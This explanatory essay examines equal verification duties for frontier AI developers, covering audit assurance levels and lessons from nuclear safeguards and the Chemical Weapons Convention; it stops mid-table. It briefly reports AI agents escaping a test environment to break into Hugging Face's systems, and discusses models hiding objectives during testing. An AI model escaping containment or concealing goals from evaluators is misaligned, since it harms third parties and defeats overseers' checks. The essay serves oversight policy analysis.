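# Equal verification duties for all frontier AI developers

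## What a verification duty is, and what treating developers equally can mean

A verification duty on an AI developer is an obligation to let outsiders check what the developer does and what it says about its systems. The duty may come from a law, a treaty, a contract or a public promise. Most of the discussion concerns frontier developers, the organisations that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States or DeepSeek in China. Other industries have had outside checks for decades. Accountants audit listed companies, aviation authorities certify aircraft, and international inspectors visit nuclear plants. AI developers have mostly tested their own models and chosen which outsiders to let in.

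That arrangement came under strain in 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, list the breach and a wave of lawsuits over harm from chatbots among the events behind new calls for independent oversight. Governments and companies have responded with laws, pledges and treaty proposals, each of which must specify which developers it covers. A company that accepts outside checks wants its rivals to accept them too. Whether any rule can satisfy that demand depends on what the outsiders examine, how thoroughly they examine it, and what "equal" means.

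### From a rule to a consequence

Verification means one party checking whether another keeps a rule or whether its claim is true. The term has a long history in arms control. A United Nations paper describes an agreed three-phase process of monitoring what the parties do, analysing the information technically, and judging whether a party complies. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, points out that verification is ordinary even in societies that run mostly on trust, where conductors check tickets and tax offices check declarations.

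Inspection is verification through access to a site, its records, its staff or its systems. An audit is a periodic outside assessment of a company against a stated standard, ending in a report. An audit may include inspections, but an inspection may also happen on its own, for example after an accident. Some developers have recently promised a closer arrangement, in which an outside assessor, called an embedded evaluator, has continuing access to internal systems and staff.

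The check is one of several steps. For example, a rule might prohibit developers from releasing a model that gives real help in making biological weapons. A developer claims that its new model gives no such help and supports the claim with evidence, perhaps test scores and a description of its safeguards. An outsider then examines the claim and the evidence. If they fail this check, there has to be a consequence, such as a fix, a delayed release or a fine.

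The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' own industry body, describes three things an outsider may do at the checking stage. It may confirm the developer's work by re-running its tests or by asking whether they measure the right thing, since a quiz on pathogens may measure general microbiology rather than the ability to build a weapon. It may apply its own methods and try to break the safeguards. Or it may lend the developer expertise and labor. The Forum concedes that this last kind of work is less about evaluating safety claims, and it seems wrong to count it as verification, though it is also called third-party assessment.

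Verification can also fail before an outside verifier is involved, if the evidence cannot support the claim. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that laws increasingly require proof that a model has no hidden objectives, while most evidence comes from watching its outputs. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. The researchers compared seven laws and guidelines, including the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers. Under each of the seven, outside verifiers lack the access that the evidence assumes they have for at least one claim. Both researchers work at a company laboratory, and their scoring rests partly on their own judgement of what access verifiers can normally get. Their argument about hidden objectives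 does not depend on the scoring, but it is narrower than the title suggests, since they accept output tests as sufficient for showing that a capability is present or for putting bounds on bias.

The last link, from findings to action, looks weak too. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, gathered findings from 449 evaluation reports. For 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific, proportionate response and attributed it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of 211 adverse findings, only once with binding action. The figures may understate what companies did, since a company that quietly fixed a fault would count as not having responded. Even so, the lack of responses the public can trace is a serious gap for a duty whose purpose is public confidence.

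### How deep a check can go

Knowing only that an outsider has checked a company is not very useful, because the check could have been three weeks of typing prompts or three years inside the building. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how confident a sceptical third party can be in an audit's conclusions, given the auditor's access and methods. Three terms from software testing describe the access. With black-box access, the auditor can query a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access adds a full view, including the weights, which are the trained numbers that make up the model.

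| Level | What it opens to the assessor | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
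| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access; samples of training logs; records of computing use; past incidents; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs, given adequate accounting of computing power | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; tampered hardware supply |
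| AAL-4, very high | Continuous presence; tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At each higher level, the auditor takes less on the company's word. At AAL-1 the auditor largely accepts the company's statements, and a typical conclusion would be that three weeks of queries turned up no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2 the auditor reproduces some of the company's own tests and confirms that the model being examined is the one customers actually use. At AAL-3 the auditor could state that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. At AAL-4 the auditor assumes an adversary with the money and motive to cheat. Brundage and colleagues call this level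 "treaty-grade" and think that verifying cooperation between the United States and China might require it.

Audits at the lower levels can be right about a developer's flagship model but miss another, riskier system, which matters for treating developers equally. Developers usually run several systems, including research versions, special versions for customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues say that a reader therefore learns little about a company as a whole from an AAL-1 audit, unless the audited system is almost all the company works on.

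They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the leading edge. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, and they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year with investment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the scope they set for AAL-2 and above as, to its authors' knowledge, the most expansive in the literature.

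The scale comes from people who want more auditing. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former policy chief at OpenAI who founded AVERI, a think tank that promotes independent audits. AVERI's funders include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, according to Fortune (2026), and staff from both organisations co-wrote the paper. This is a reason to treat the readiness dates with some caution. The account of what each level misses is less of a concern, because it runs against the advocates' interest.

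Real checks can offer less time and model access than AAL-1, the lowest level. Goyal and colleagues describe one such check after the Hugging Face breach, in which three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

### Three senses of equality

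Developers who ask for equal treatment may want any of three things. The first is the same rule, meaning one duty worded identically for everyone. The second is the same burden, meaning each developer bears a similar cost or intrusion relative to its size and its secrets. The third is the same assurance, meaning outsiders can be equally confident about each developer, even if the checks differ.

A hypothetical case shows how these differ. A law requires every frontier developer to host auditors for three months a year, assign ten employees to them, and give them full query access to its main model. Alder has 5,000 employees, one public model and a dozen secret internal ones. Birch has 50 employees and a single model. Cedar has 500 employees and publishes its weights, so anyone can run, test and change its model.

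The same rule places a different burden on each of the three developers and provides a different level of assurance about each. Ten people are 0.2 percent of the staff at Alder, 2 percent at Cedar and 20 percent at Birch. The auditors see nearly everything at Birch, but only one model out of thirteen at Alder. At Cedar they test the model thoroughly, but any user who downloads it can remove the safeguards, so a good finding about those safeguards is not evidence about the copies running elsewhere.

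Suppose the legislature now requires one employee from Birch, ten from Cedar and a hundred from Alder. Each gives up 2 percent of its staff, so the burden is equal by that measure. The text now contains three duties, though a drafter could easily combine them into one formula and claim that the rule is the same for everyone as well. Assurance is no more equal than before, because Alder still has a hundred employees answering questions about one model, and Birch's single employee may be unable to answer them all.

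Or the law might tell the auditors to stay until they are equally confident about every company. They would spend years at Alder, with access to all its models and its records of computing use, but only a few weeks at Birch. At Cedar they would need hardly any access to the model, but they would study how the company decided to publish it and test how it behaves with the safeguards removed. Assurance would be much closer to equal, but the duties would differ, and Alder's would be the heaviest. Cedar would still be hard to verify, because auditors can't learn what strangers do with its model even with full access to the company. Brundage and colleagues wrote their levels for models whose weights stay private and say that only part of the framework applies to published ones. However, the Frontier Model Forum notes that open models can make it easier for assessors to repeat a test.

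Experiments by Goyal and colleagues bear on whether different checks can yield the same confidence. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each one's size, number of queries and access to a model's internals. Queries and auditor size mattered more than access for estimating whether a model treats two groups differently, but access was decisive for catching a developer that reports a false response. For detecting lies by a language model, giving the auditor access to a first hidden layer was crucial, while more data and a larger auditor helped only modestly. So more data or computing power can make up for missing access in some audits but not others. The first two experiments used small purpose-built classifiers and the third used four open-weight language models, so the results don't establish how much extra data or computing power would make up for missing access in a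 frontier audit. They do suggest that a law could aim for the same assurance without requiring identical access, provided it specifies which claim the auditor is to check.

Rival developers have most reason to care about rule and burden, because they affect competition. Neighbouring states and members of the public have more reason to care about assurance. A scheme can easily satisfy one of these groups without satisfying the other.

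### Outsiders

The points above concern developers that the duty binds. An outsider is a state or developer that the duty does not bind, and there are four ways to be one.

- A state may stay out of an agreement. No treaty yet sends inspectors to AI developers, so the plain examples are nuclear: India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- A company may decline to sign. The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the signatories as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon attended and did not sign, as Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the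 Trump AI accord*, reported.
- A developer may fall below a threshold, a line in computing power, revenue or capability above which a duty applies. California's SB 53 requires a published safety framework only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a laboratory with an equally capable model and smaller sales need not write one.
- A developer inside the rule may do work that the rule exempts. SB 53 also requires reports of critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues note that its definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face breach began in a test and did not trigger the reporting duty.

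The last way is easy to overlook because the company is listed as covered. Verification duties can apply to a firm's public model but not to the system it runs in its own laboratory.

Developers that accept checks are affected by those that don't, first because checks cost money, take staff time and expose some secrets. Brundage and colleagues warn that selective participation may disadvantage responsible developers, while a less careful rival makes similar safety claims without these burdens. They also see benefits to participating. An audited company may win government contracts or better insurance, and consumer product firms pay for independent testing because buyers avoid goods without it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether customers can tell a checked developer from an unchecked one, and whether they care.

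A company may accept the commercial loss and still doubt that submitting to checks achieves much. If five developers submit and a sixth with an equally capable model does not, the public remains exposed to the risk from the sixth. An accident there would also hurt the other five, as Three Mile Island set back the whole nuclear industry. Partial coverage therefore reduces risk by less than the number of participating companies suggests, though it still helps because auditors who work with several companies can pass on good practice from one to another.

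Developers may also move work outside the scope of a verification duty. A developer could train a model in another country, hand a project to an affiliate below the threshold, or keep a system internal that it would otherwise have released. This prediction is based on incentives, and mandatory audits of frontier developers are too new for anyone to have tested it. It implies that a duty's scope can change behaviour both inside and outside that scope, which is a reason to examine the scope as closely as the checks the duty requires.

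Four questions make it possible to compare schemes as different as a weapons treaty and a state law on AI:

1. Who is checked? The answer has to name the sites, systems and activities as well as the parties, since a company can be covered while its riskiest work is not.
2. Who is exempt, and why? Sparing a small firm an unbearable cost is a different reason from protecting a military secret, or from needing a powerful party's signature.
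3. How does the scheme reach outsiders? It may tie checks to trade or market access, offer benefits for joining, watch from a distance, or do nothing.
4. Who bears the cost? Besides the auditor's fee, which Brundage and colleagues put very roughly at anything from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million a year, there are staff hours, delays and the risk that a secret leaks, and these may fall on someone other than whoever pays the bill.

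## Nuclear safeguards, which bind some states and not others

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, divides its members into two classes and requires inspections of only one. Nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states. They promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III requires them to accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspections to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In exchange, Article IV recognises their right to civil nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but sets no deadline.

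The exemption therefore favours the states with the most dangerous programmes, whereas a law like California's SB 53 spares smaller companies. The nuclear case is still useful for thinking about AI developers, because the safeguards have been in place for more than fifty years and one of the first objections to them was commercial. States that had to accept inspectors feared losing business to states that did not.

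### How Article III came to cover one class

States never came close to agreeing that all of them should be inspected. According to Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013), which draws on David Fischer's history of the IAEA, nobody seriously proposed applying safeguards in the nuclear-armed states for many years after the agency was founded in 1957. Those states already had the weapons, and the treaty's advocates mainly wanted to stop others from getting them. The New Zealand newspaper Press also reported in *Nuclear Treaty Appeals* (1967) that the Soviet Union had consistently refused to admit foreign inspectors.

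Even the terms for inspecting states without nuclear weapons were hard to settle. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty that left the safeguards article blank. Western European states wanted to keep their own inspectorate, Euratom. The Soviet Union distrusted an arrangement in which West Germany's partners would verify its compliance. According to a State Department history of the talks, an American negotiator in Geneva tried out the phrase "all source or special fissionable materials in all peaceful nuclear activities", which in practice means uranium, plutonium and thorium in civil use. The United States also held that Euratom's safeguards had to continue and that states needed a transition period. The final article accommodated Euratom by letting states conclude agreements with the IAEA singly or as a group.

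West Germany, Japan and other industrial states without nuclear weapons objected to the whole arrangement. They had growing civil nuclear industries and expected to compete with American and British firms for reactor and fuel contracts. An inspector who walks through a plant learns how it works and may pass that on, and visits interrupt production. Arms Control Wonk describes the complaint as one of discrimination, since the law would expose one group's industry to intrusive surveillance but not the other's. These states were asking for the same burden, in the sense used in the previous section.

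President Lyndon Johnson replied on 2 December 1967 that the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". He promised that once safeguards applied under the treaty, the IAEA could inspect all nuclear activities in the United States except those "with direct national security significance". Press reported that the offer covered more than 80 reactors and left only six closed to inspection, all in military establishments. Officials in Washington stressed that the offer was voluntary, because the draft treaty provided for inspection only in countries without nuclear weapons.

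Johnson's offer would equalise the burden on industry but add hardly any assurance. Inspecting an American power reactor would expose an American company to the same interruptions and risk of leaks as its German competitor, but it would not show whether the United States was making nuclear weapons, which it openly was. Less than seven weeks after making the offer, Johnson (1968) announced in *Statement by the President on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* that the Soviet Union would join the United States in submitting a complete draft with "an agreed safeguards article".

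### What became of the offer

All five nuclear-weapon states eventually signed voluntary-offer agreements with the IAEA. Each state lists civil plants, and the agency may choose to inspect some of them or none. According to Arms Control Wonk, the American and British agreements on paper cover roughly what Johnson pledged to open, while the French, Russian and Chinese ones are narrower. None gives the agency nearly as much access as it has in a non-nuclear-weapon state.

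The United States has listed roughly 300 plants as eligible for inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the agency has usually inspected only a handful at a time. The main reason is money. Inspecting American reactors reveals little or nothing new and takes inspectors away from countries that might be diverting nuclear material. While Mohamed ElBaradei ran the IAEA, from 1997 to 2009, its policy was to add safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states only if they brought a specific benefit or a member paid for them.

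Nuclear-weapon states sometimes underwent inspections that the treaty did not require, because a member paid for them or a contract called for them. The United States paid the IAEA to verify the dilution of highly enriched uranium. Russia supplied two enrichment plants to China and required safeguards on one of them under the supply agreement. Some customers of French and British reprocessing plants included safeguards on their plutonium in their contracts.

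Inspecting all the civil plants in these states would be more informative than inspecting a few, because it could show that no civil material was moving into weapons. But in the 1990s the IAEA calculated internally that covering all civil nuclear activities in the five states would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget. In 1996 the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that safeguarding all nuclear material at about 875 locations in the five states plus India, Israel and Pakistan would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year, when the agency's total requirement was 8,200.

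The weapon states largely signed the agreements they had promised to sign, but their offer to bear an equal burden failed in practice because the IAEA had a fixed budget and spent it where inspection would add the most assurance. Anyone who promises that an exempt party will voluntarily submit to the same checks has to say who will pay for checks that the inspectorate considers a poor use of its time.

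### What the objectors won instead

The industrial states gained more from the detailed terms of inspection than from Johnson's gesture. The IAEA's model agreement for non-nuclear-weapon states, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972), addresses the commercial objection at length. Safeguards must not hamper a state's economic or technological development. The agency must protect commercial and industrial secrets and may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a state regards a plant's design as particularly sensitive, inspectors read the documents on the state's premises and leave them there.

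The state can also reject individual inspectors and send its own officials to accompany those it accepts. Inspectors may not operate any equipment in a plant or direct its staff. The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine visit to the most sensitive plants and a week's notice for most others, although it may make some visits unannounced. Most importantly, inspectors on routine visits may go only to "strategic points" that the state and the agency have agreed in advance, where instruments and measurements can track the flow of material.

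The agreement also lets a state take material out of safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as fuel for a submarine reactor. The state must tell the IAEA how much material it is taking out and promise not to make explosives with it. The agency has no say over the military activity and no right to classified knowledge of it. The state's safeguards duty otherwise covers all of its peaceful nuclear activities.

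These limits made inspection tolerable to industry but reduced the assurance it could give. Inspectors who visited only agreed points could confirm a state's accounts but miss work it had never declared. Iraq, a treaty member under inspection, ran a secret weapons programme through the 1980s, partly at a site that inspectors were visiting. The IAEA discovered the programme's extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. In principle the agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had to consult the state first and take any disagreement to its governing board.

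### The layers now in force

The system has since grown into several layers. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025. Subtracting the five nuclear-weapon states and the three non-treaty states that have narrower agreements leaves 183 with comprehensive agreements.

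| Layer | States | What it opens to the IAEA | What the IAEA can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement (INFCIRC/153) | 183 | All nuclear material in peaceful activities; routine access to agreed points | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Additional Protocol, on top of a comprehensive agreement | 138 of the 183 | More information, and access at short notice to other places | With enough evidence, all material stayed in peaceful use, including any the state might have hidden |
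| Small quantities protocol, which lightens a comprehensive agreement | 99 of the 183 | Very little under the original text; reports and some inspections under the revised one | Nothing under the original text, which 13 states still have |
| Item-specific agreement (INFCIRC/66) | India, Israel, Pakistan | Named plants, equipment and material | Those items stayed in peaceful use |
| Voluntary-offer agreement | The five nuclear-weapon states | Plants that the IAEA picks from the state's list | Material in the selected plants stayed in peaceful use |

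The IAEA developed the Additional Protocol in response to safeguards failures in Iraq and North Korea, and its members approved a model text in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol reports on its research, uranium mining and exports as well as its stocks of nuclear material. It also gives inspectors "complementary access" to places outside the agreed inspection points. Japan's mission in Vienna now describes a comprehensive safeguards agreement combined with the protocol as "the current verification standard". It argues that without the protocol the agency cannot give credible assurance that a state has no undeclared activities. Japan resisted intrusive inspection in the 1960s but now organises the group of states that promotes the protocol.

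All five nuclear-weapon states also have Additional Protocols, but the duties they accepted differ. Hiroshima for Peace reports that the American protocol provides for complementary access much as a non-nuclear-weapon state's does, but with an exclusion for national security. The British and French protocols allow somewhat limited access, and the Chinese and Russian ones allow none. Counting signatures would therefore be a misleading way to judge how equally the protocol binds states.

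Small quantities protocols exist for states with little or no nuclear material, where regular inspections would waste time. The original version went further than this justified by suspending both the state's duty to file a first report on its material and the IAEA's right to verify anything. For decades, the IAEA therefore had little means of checking that these states still qualified. Its governors adopted a stricter text in 2005. Saudi Arabia, which has plans for nuclear power, kept the original text until it gave up its protocol altogether in the year to June 2025. The IAEA now refuses to draw any conclusion about the 13 states that remain on the old text. An exemption based on size needs some continuing check that the exempt party is still small.

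For states outside the treaty, the older kind of agreement covers specified facilities or materials rather than the whole country. A 1989 IAEA paper describes the basic promise as accepting safeguards on those items so that the agency can verify that they serve no military purpose. A state can run an uninspected weapons reactor a few miles from an inspected civil one without breaking the agreement. For 2024, the IAEA reported that the safeguarded items in India, Israel and Pakistan "remained in peaceful activities", but it drew no conclusion about items outside safeguards.

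The most recent layer of safeguards is state-by-state planning. IAEA staff identify the routes a country could take to obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting plutonium from a declared store or building a hidden enrichment plant. They estimate how long each route would take and classify it as near term (two years or less), medium term or long term (five years or more). They set higher detection goals for short routes and routes through sensitive material, which leads to more inspection. The IAEA says this allows it "to differentiate between States without discrimination". By mid-2025 it had applied a revised version of the method to 45 states, almost all of which could expect the same number of visits or fewer.

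The IAEA's state-level approach aims for the same assurance by applying one method to every state, though the inspections differ from state to state. Some states distrust it because a judgement about a country's capabilities is harder to contest than a count of its reactors. Russia in particular has objected to what it sees as an expansion of the agency's authority. The IAEA has started with the states that already accept the most access, and will consider the nuclear-weapon states, along with India, Israel and Pakistan, only later.

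### One formula and very different loads

Even the original rule for comprehensive agreements places very unequal burdens on the states it binds. Paragraph 80 of INFCIRC/153 limits how many man-days of routine inspection the agency may carry out each year. A man-day is one inspector with access to a plant for up to eight hours, and a man-year is 300 man-days.

The limit depends on the kind of plant and on E, the larger of its stock and its yearly throughput of nuclear material, measured in effective kilograms. This unit weights material roughly by its usefulness for weapons. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 250 tonnes of ordinary reactor fuel at 4 percent come to 250,000 × 0.04², or 400 effective kilograms. For plants above five effective kilograms,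 the ceilings are:

- for each reactor or sealed store, one sixth of a man-year, or 50 man-days;
- for any other plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, 30 × √E man-days, but never less than 1.5 man-years, or 450 man-days;
- for all remaining plants, one third of a man-year plus 0.4 × √E man-days, or 100 + 0.4 × √E.

A plant holding 400 kilograms of plutonium has a ceiling of 600 man-days of inspection (30 × 20). A factory with 250 tonnes of reactor fuel has the same 400 effective kilograms, but its ceiling is 108 man-days (100 + 0.4 × 20). The difference makes sense for assurance because a thief or a government could turn the plutonium into a weapon much sooner. But the plutonium plant's operator may have to host more than five times as many inspector-days as the fuel factory's.

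Within the plutonium category, the square root makes the load grow more slowly than the plant.

| Material in the plant (effective kg) | 30 × √E | Ceiling in man-days a year | Man-days per effective kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 150 | 450 (the minimum) | 18 |
| 225 | 450 | 450 | 2 |
| 400 | 600 | 600 | 1.5 |
| 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0.75 |
| 8,000 | 2,683 | 2,683 | 0.34 |

A plant with four times the material faces only twice the inspection. Below 225 effective kilograms the minimum applies, so a small plant can face the same 450 man-days as one nine times its size. Relative to the material it handles, the smallest plant in the table faces more than fifty times the inspection load of the largest. A drafter could defend this by arguing that a few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb, and some inspection work is the same, in any plant, but a small operator would still be right to complain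 about the burden.

Totals for whole countries differ even more. A state with ten reactors and no other plants has a ceiling of 500 man-days. Adding the fuel factory described above raises the ceiling to 608, and adding a reprocessing plant that separates 1,600 kilograms of plutonium a year raises it to 1,808. A nuclear-weapon state with the same twelve plants is not obliged to accept any routine inspection. The last row of the table is close to the case of Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, designed to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year.

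These are maximums, and the agency must inspect no more than it needs to for safeguards to work. It considers how good the state's own accounting is, whether material is in sealed items or loose powder, and how far the country depends on others for fuel. But inspection effort still depended much more on the size and type of a country's nuclear industry than on whether anyone suspected it of seeking a bomb. In the 1980s and 1990s, Canada, West Germany and Japan together accounted for, by common estimate, more than half of the agency's inspection effort, though few governments expected any of them to build a bomb. Two of these countries had warned in 1967 that roughly this would happen.

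A state under safeguards can now qualify for fewer routine inspections if it accepts the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and the IAEA then concludes that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful use. For an AI developer too, the number of days an auditor spends on site may be a poor measure of how intrusive the audit is.

The IAEA's field work is large but thinly spread. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, along with nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals checked. Cameras and seals provide much of the monitoring between visits, which also reduces disruption at the plants.

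### India and the price of staying out

The treaty affects non-members mainly through trade. Article III bars every member, including the nuclear-weapon states, from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, exporting states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. In 1992 the group went further than the treaty and required the buyer to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. Treaty members endorsed the same condition in 1995. India could not meet this condition because it meant to keep its weapons programme.

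In 2005 the United States and India agreed to look for a way around the condition. India promised to separate its civil plants from its military ones and to put 14 of its 22 existing or planned power reactors under IAEA safeguards by 2014. Six of the 14 were already under safeguards or due to be, so the new commitment covered eight. India chose which plants to list as civil and left out its fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons.

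The listed plants face serious inspection. Under the *Official Text of India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Part II* (2008), India sends the agency between two and twelve routine reports a year on each reactor, and inspectors should if possible visit a new reactor just before it starts up. India must also notify the agency before sending safeguarded material abroad, so that inspectors can check substantial shipments. An Indian operator's duties at a civil reactor look fairly similar to a Japanese operator's, but the two states differ greatly in what they may do elsewhere.

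The IAEA's board approved the agreement in August 2008, and on 6 September the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its condition. The group works by consensus, and several treaty members resisted. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest, seeking terms such as an end to trade if India conducted another nuclear test. They gave way under heavy American pressure, after India's foreign minister restated the country's voluntary moratorium on testing. At later treaty meetings, non-aligned states complained that suppliers had given a country outside the treaty the same access to trade that members had earned by renouncing nuclear weapons.

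Supporters, including ElBaradei, argued that India was not going to disarm or join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that inspecting more of its reactors was better than inspecting fewer. Critics replied that imported uranium for the civil plants would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs, which no inspection of those plants could detect. Both claims can be true, so whether the deal improved assurance depends on which effect was larger. Its effect on incentives is easier to see. Pakistan asked for similar treatment, and after the United States refused, China agreed to build more reactors there despite the suppliers' rule. Trade gives states a reason to accept inspection only while the main suppliers are willing to lose a large customer, and they were not willing to lose India as a market and partner.

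### For and against the unequal bargain

The best argument for the NPT's inequality is that the choice in 1968 was between inspecting most states and inspecting almost none. The Soviet Union would not admit inspectors, so it would not have signed a treaty that required it to, and the United States probably would not have signed one either. Negotiators later secured inspections of every member under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but those members had agreed to give up the weapons altogether.

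Defenders of the bargain also credit it with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) says American intelligence had warned of as many as 15 countries with incentives to become nuclear powers. It counts only five that developed weapons after the treaty was signed: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. Of these, only North Korea built weapons after joining the treaty, and it announced its withdrawal before its first test. South Africa built its bombs outside the treaty and joined in 1991 after giving them up.

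This record is impressive, but it does not isolate the treaty's effect, which the Archive concedes is open to debate. Governments that do not want nuclear weapons are more likely to sign a promise not to build them. American security guarantees gave West Germany and Japan another reason not to build them, and bombs are expensive. The treaty probably helped, because a state that joined could expect its neighbours to be under inspection as well, but nobody can say how many of the ten expected nuclear powers failed to emerge because of it.

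The case against begins with Article VI, in which the nuclear-weapon states promised only to negotiate disarmament, while the non-nuclear-weapon states accepted inspection at once. More than fifty years later, all five nuclear-weapon states still have arsenals. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the non-nuclear-weapon states could no longer threaten to let it lapse.

Resentment over these unequal duties has made stricter checks harder to obtain. Brazil's 2008 national defence strategy ruled out any further treaty restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament, and Brazil still has no Additional Protocol. Egypt has also refused one, citing Israel's absence from the treaty. In mid-2025, 45 states with comprehensive agreements lacked the protocol. Many are small countries with little nuclear activity and perhaps little interest in the question,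 so the number overstates how many states are protesting. Brazil and Egypt matter more, because Brazil enriches uranium and Egypt is building its first power reactors in a tense region.

The rule also depends on bound states continuing to cooperate. After attacks on its nuclear sites, Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). According to Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026), the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its General Conference that inspectors had carried out one inspection in Iran in more than six months and could no longer account continuously for its uranium enriched up to 60 percent. Iran's legal duty is as broad as Germany's, but it now provides far less assurance. The war and the long dispute over enrichment explain this better than the treaty's division of states into two classes, and a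 treaty with equal duties might have fared no better.

Extending inspections in the nuclear-weapon states would be the obvious way to address the complaint of discrimination, and treaty members called for this in 2010, subject to available resources. Arms Control Wonk argues that it would probably not win over the states that now withhold support for new measures, because most of them care far more about disarmament than about equal safeguards. That seems right for Brazil, which says its support depends on progress on disarmament. West Germany and Japan had a different grievance in 1967, which inspections of their American competitors could at least have reduced.

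## The Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspects every member

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons for all its members, with no privileged group like the five nuclear-weapon states. Every member must destroy any chemical weapons it has, declare the plants that make or use certain chemicals, and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The treaty opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. By 2025 it had 193 members.

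Negotiators could get an equal ban partly because the United States had already decided it did not need the weapons. Jonathan Tucker writes in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that in 1985 Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised to give up chemical weapons for any purpose, even retaliation, once the treaty took effect. Joining the treaty was a way to get other countries to give them up too. But the ingredients of nerve gas and mustard gas are also used in pesticides, plastics and inks, so checking the ban meant inspecting ordinary chemical companies, which revived the old arguments about burden and trade secrets.

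### Which plants count

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how useful they are in war and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 lists chemical weapons and a few of their immediate ingredients, which have hardly any peaceful use. A state may keep no more than one tonne of these in total, for research, medicine or developing protection such as gas masks. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. The convention also covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because their equipment could be adapted to make weapons.

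| Class | Examples | Declare above (per year) | Inspect above (per year) | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | 100 g for research, medical or pharmaceutical work; any amount for protective work | Every declared facility | 24 hours | No limit |
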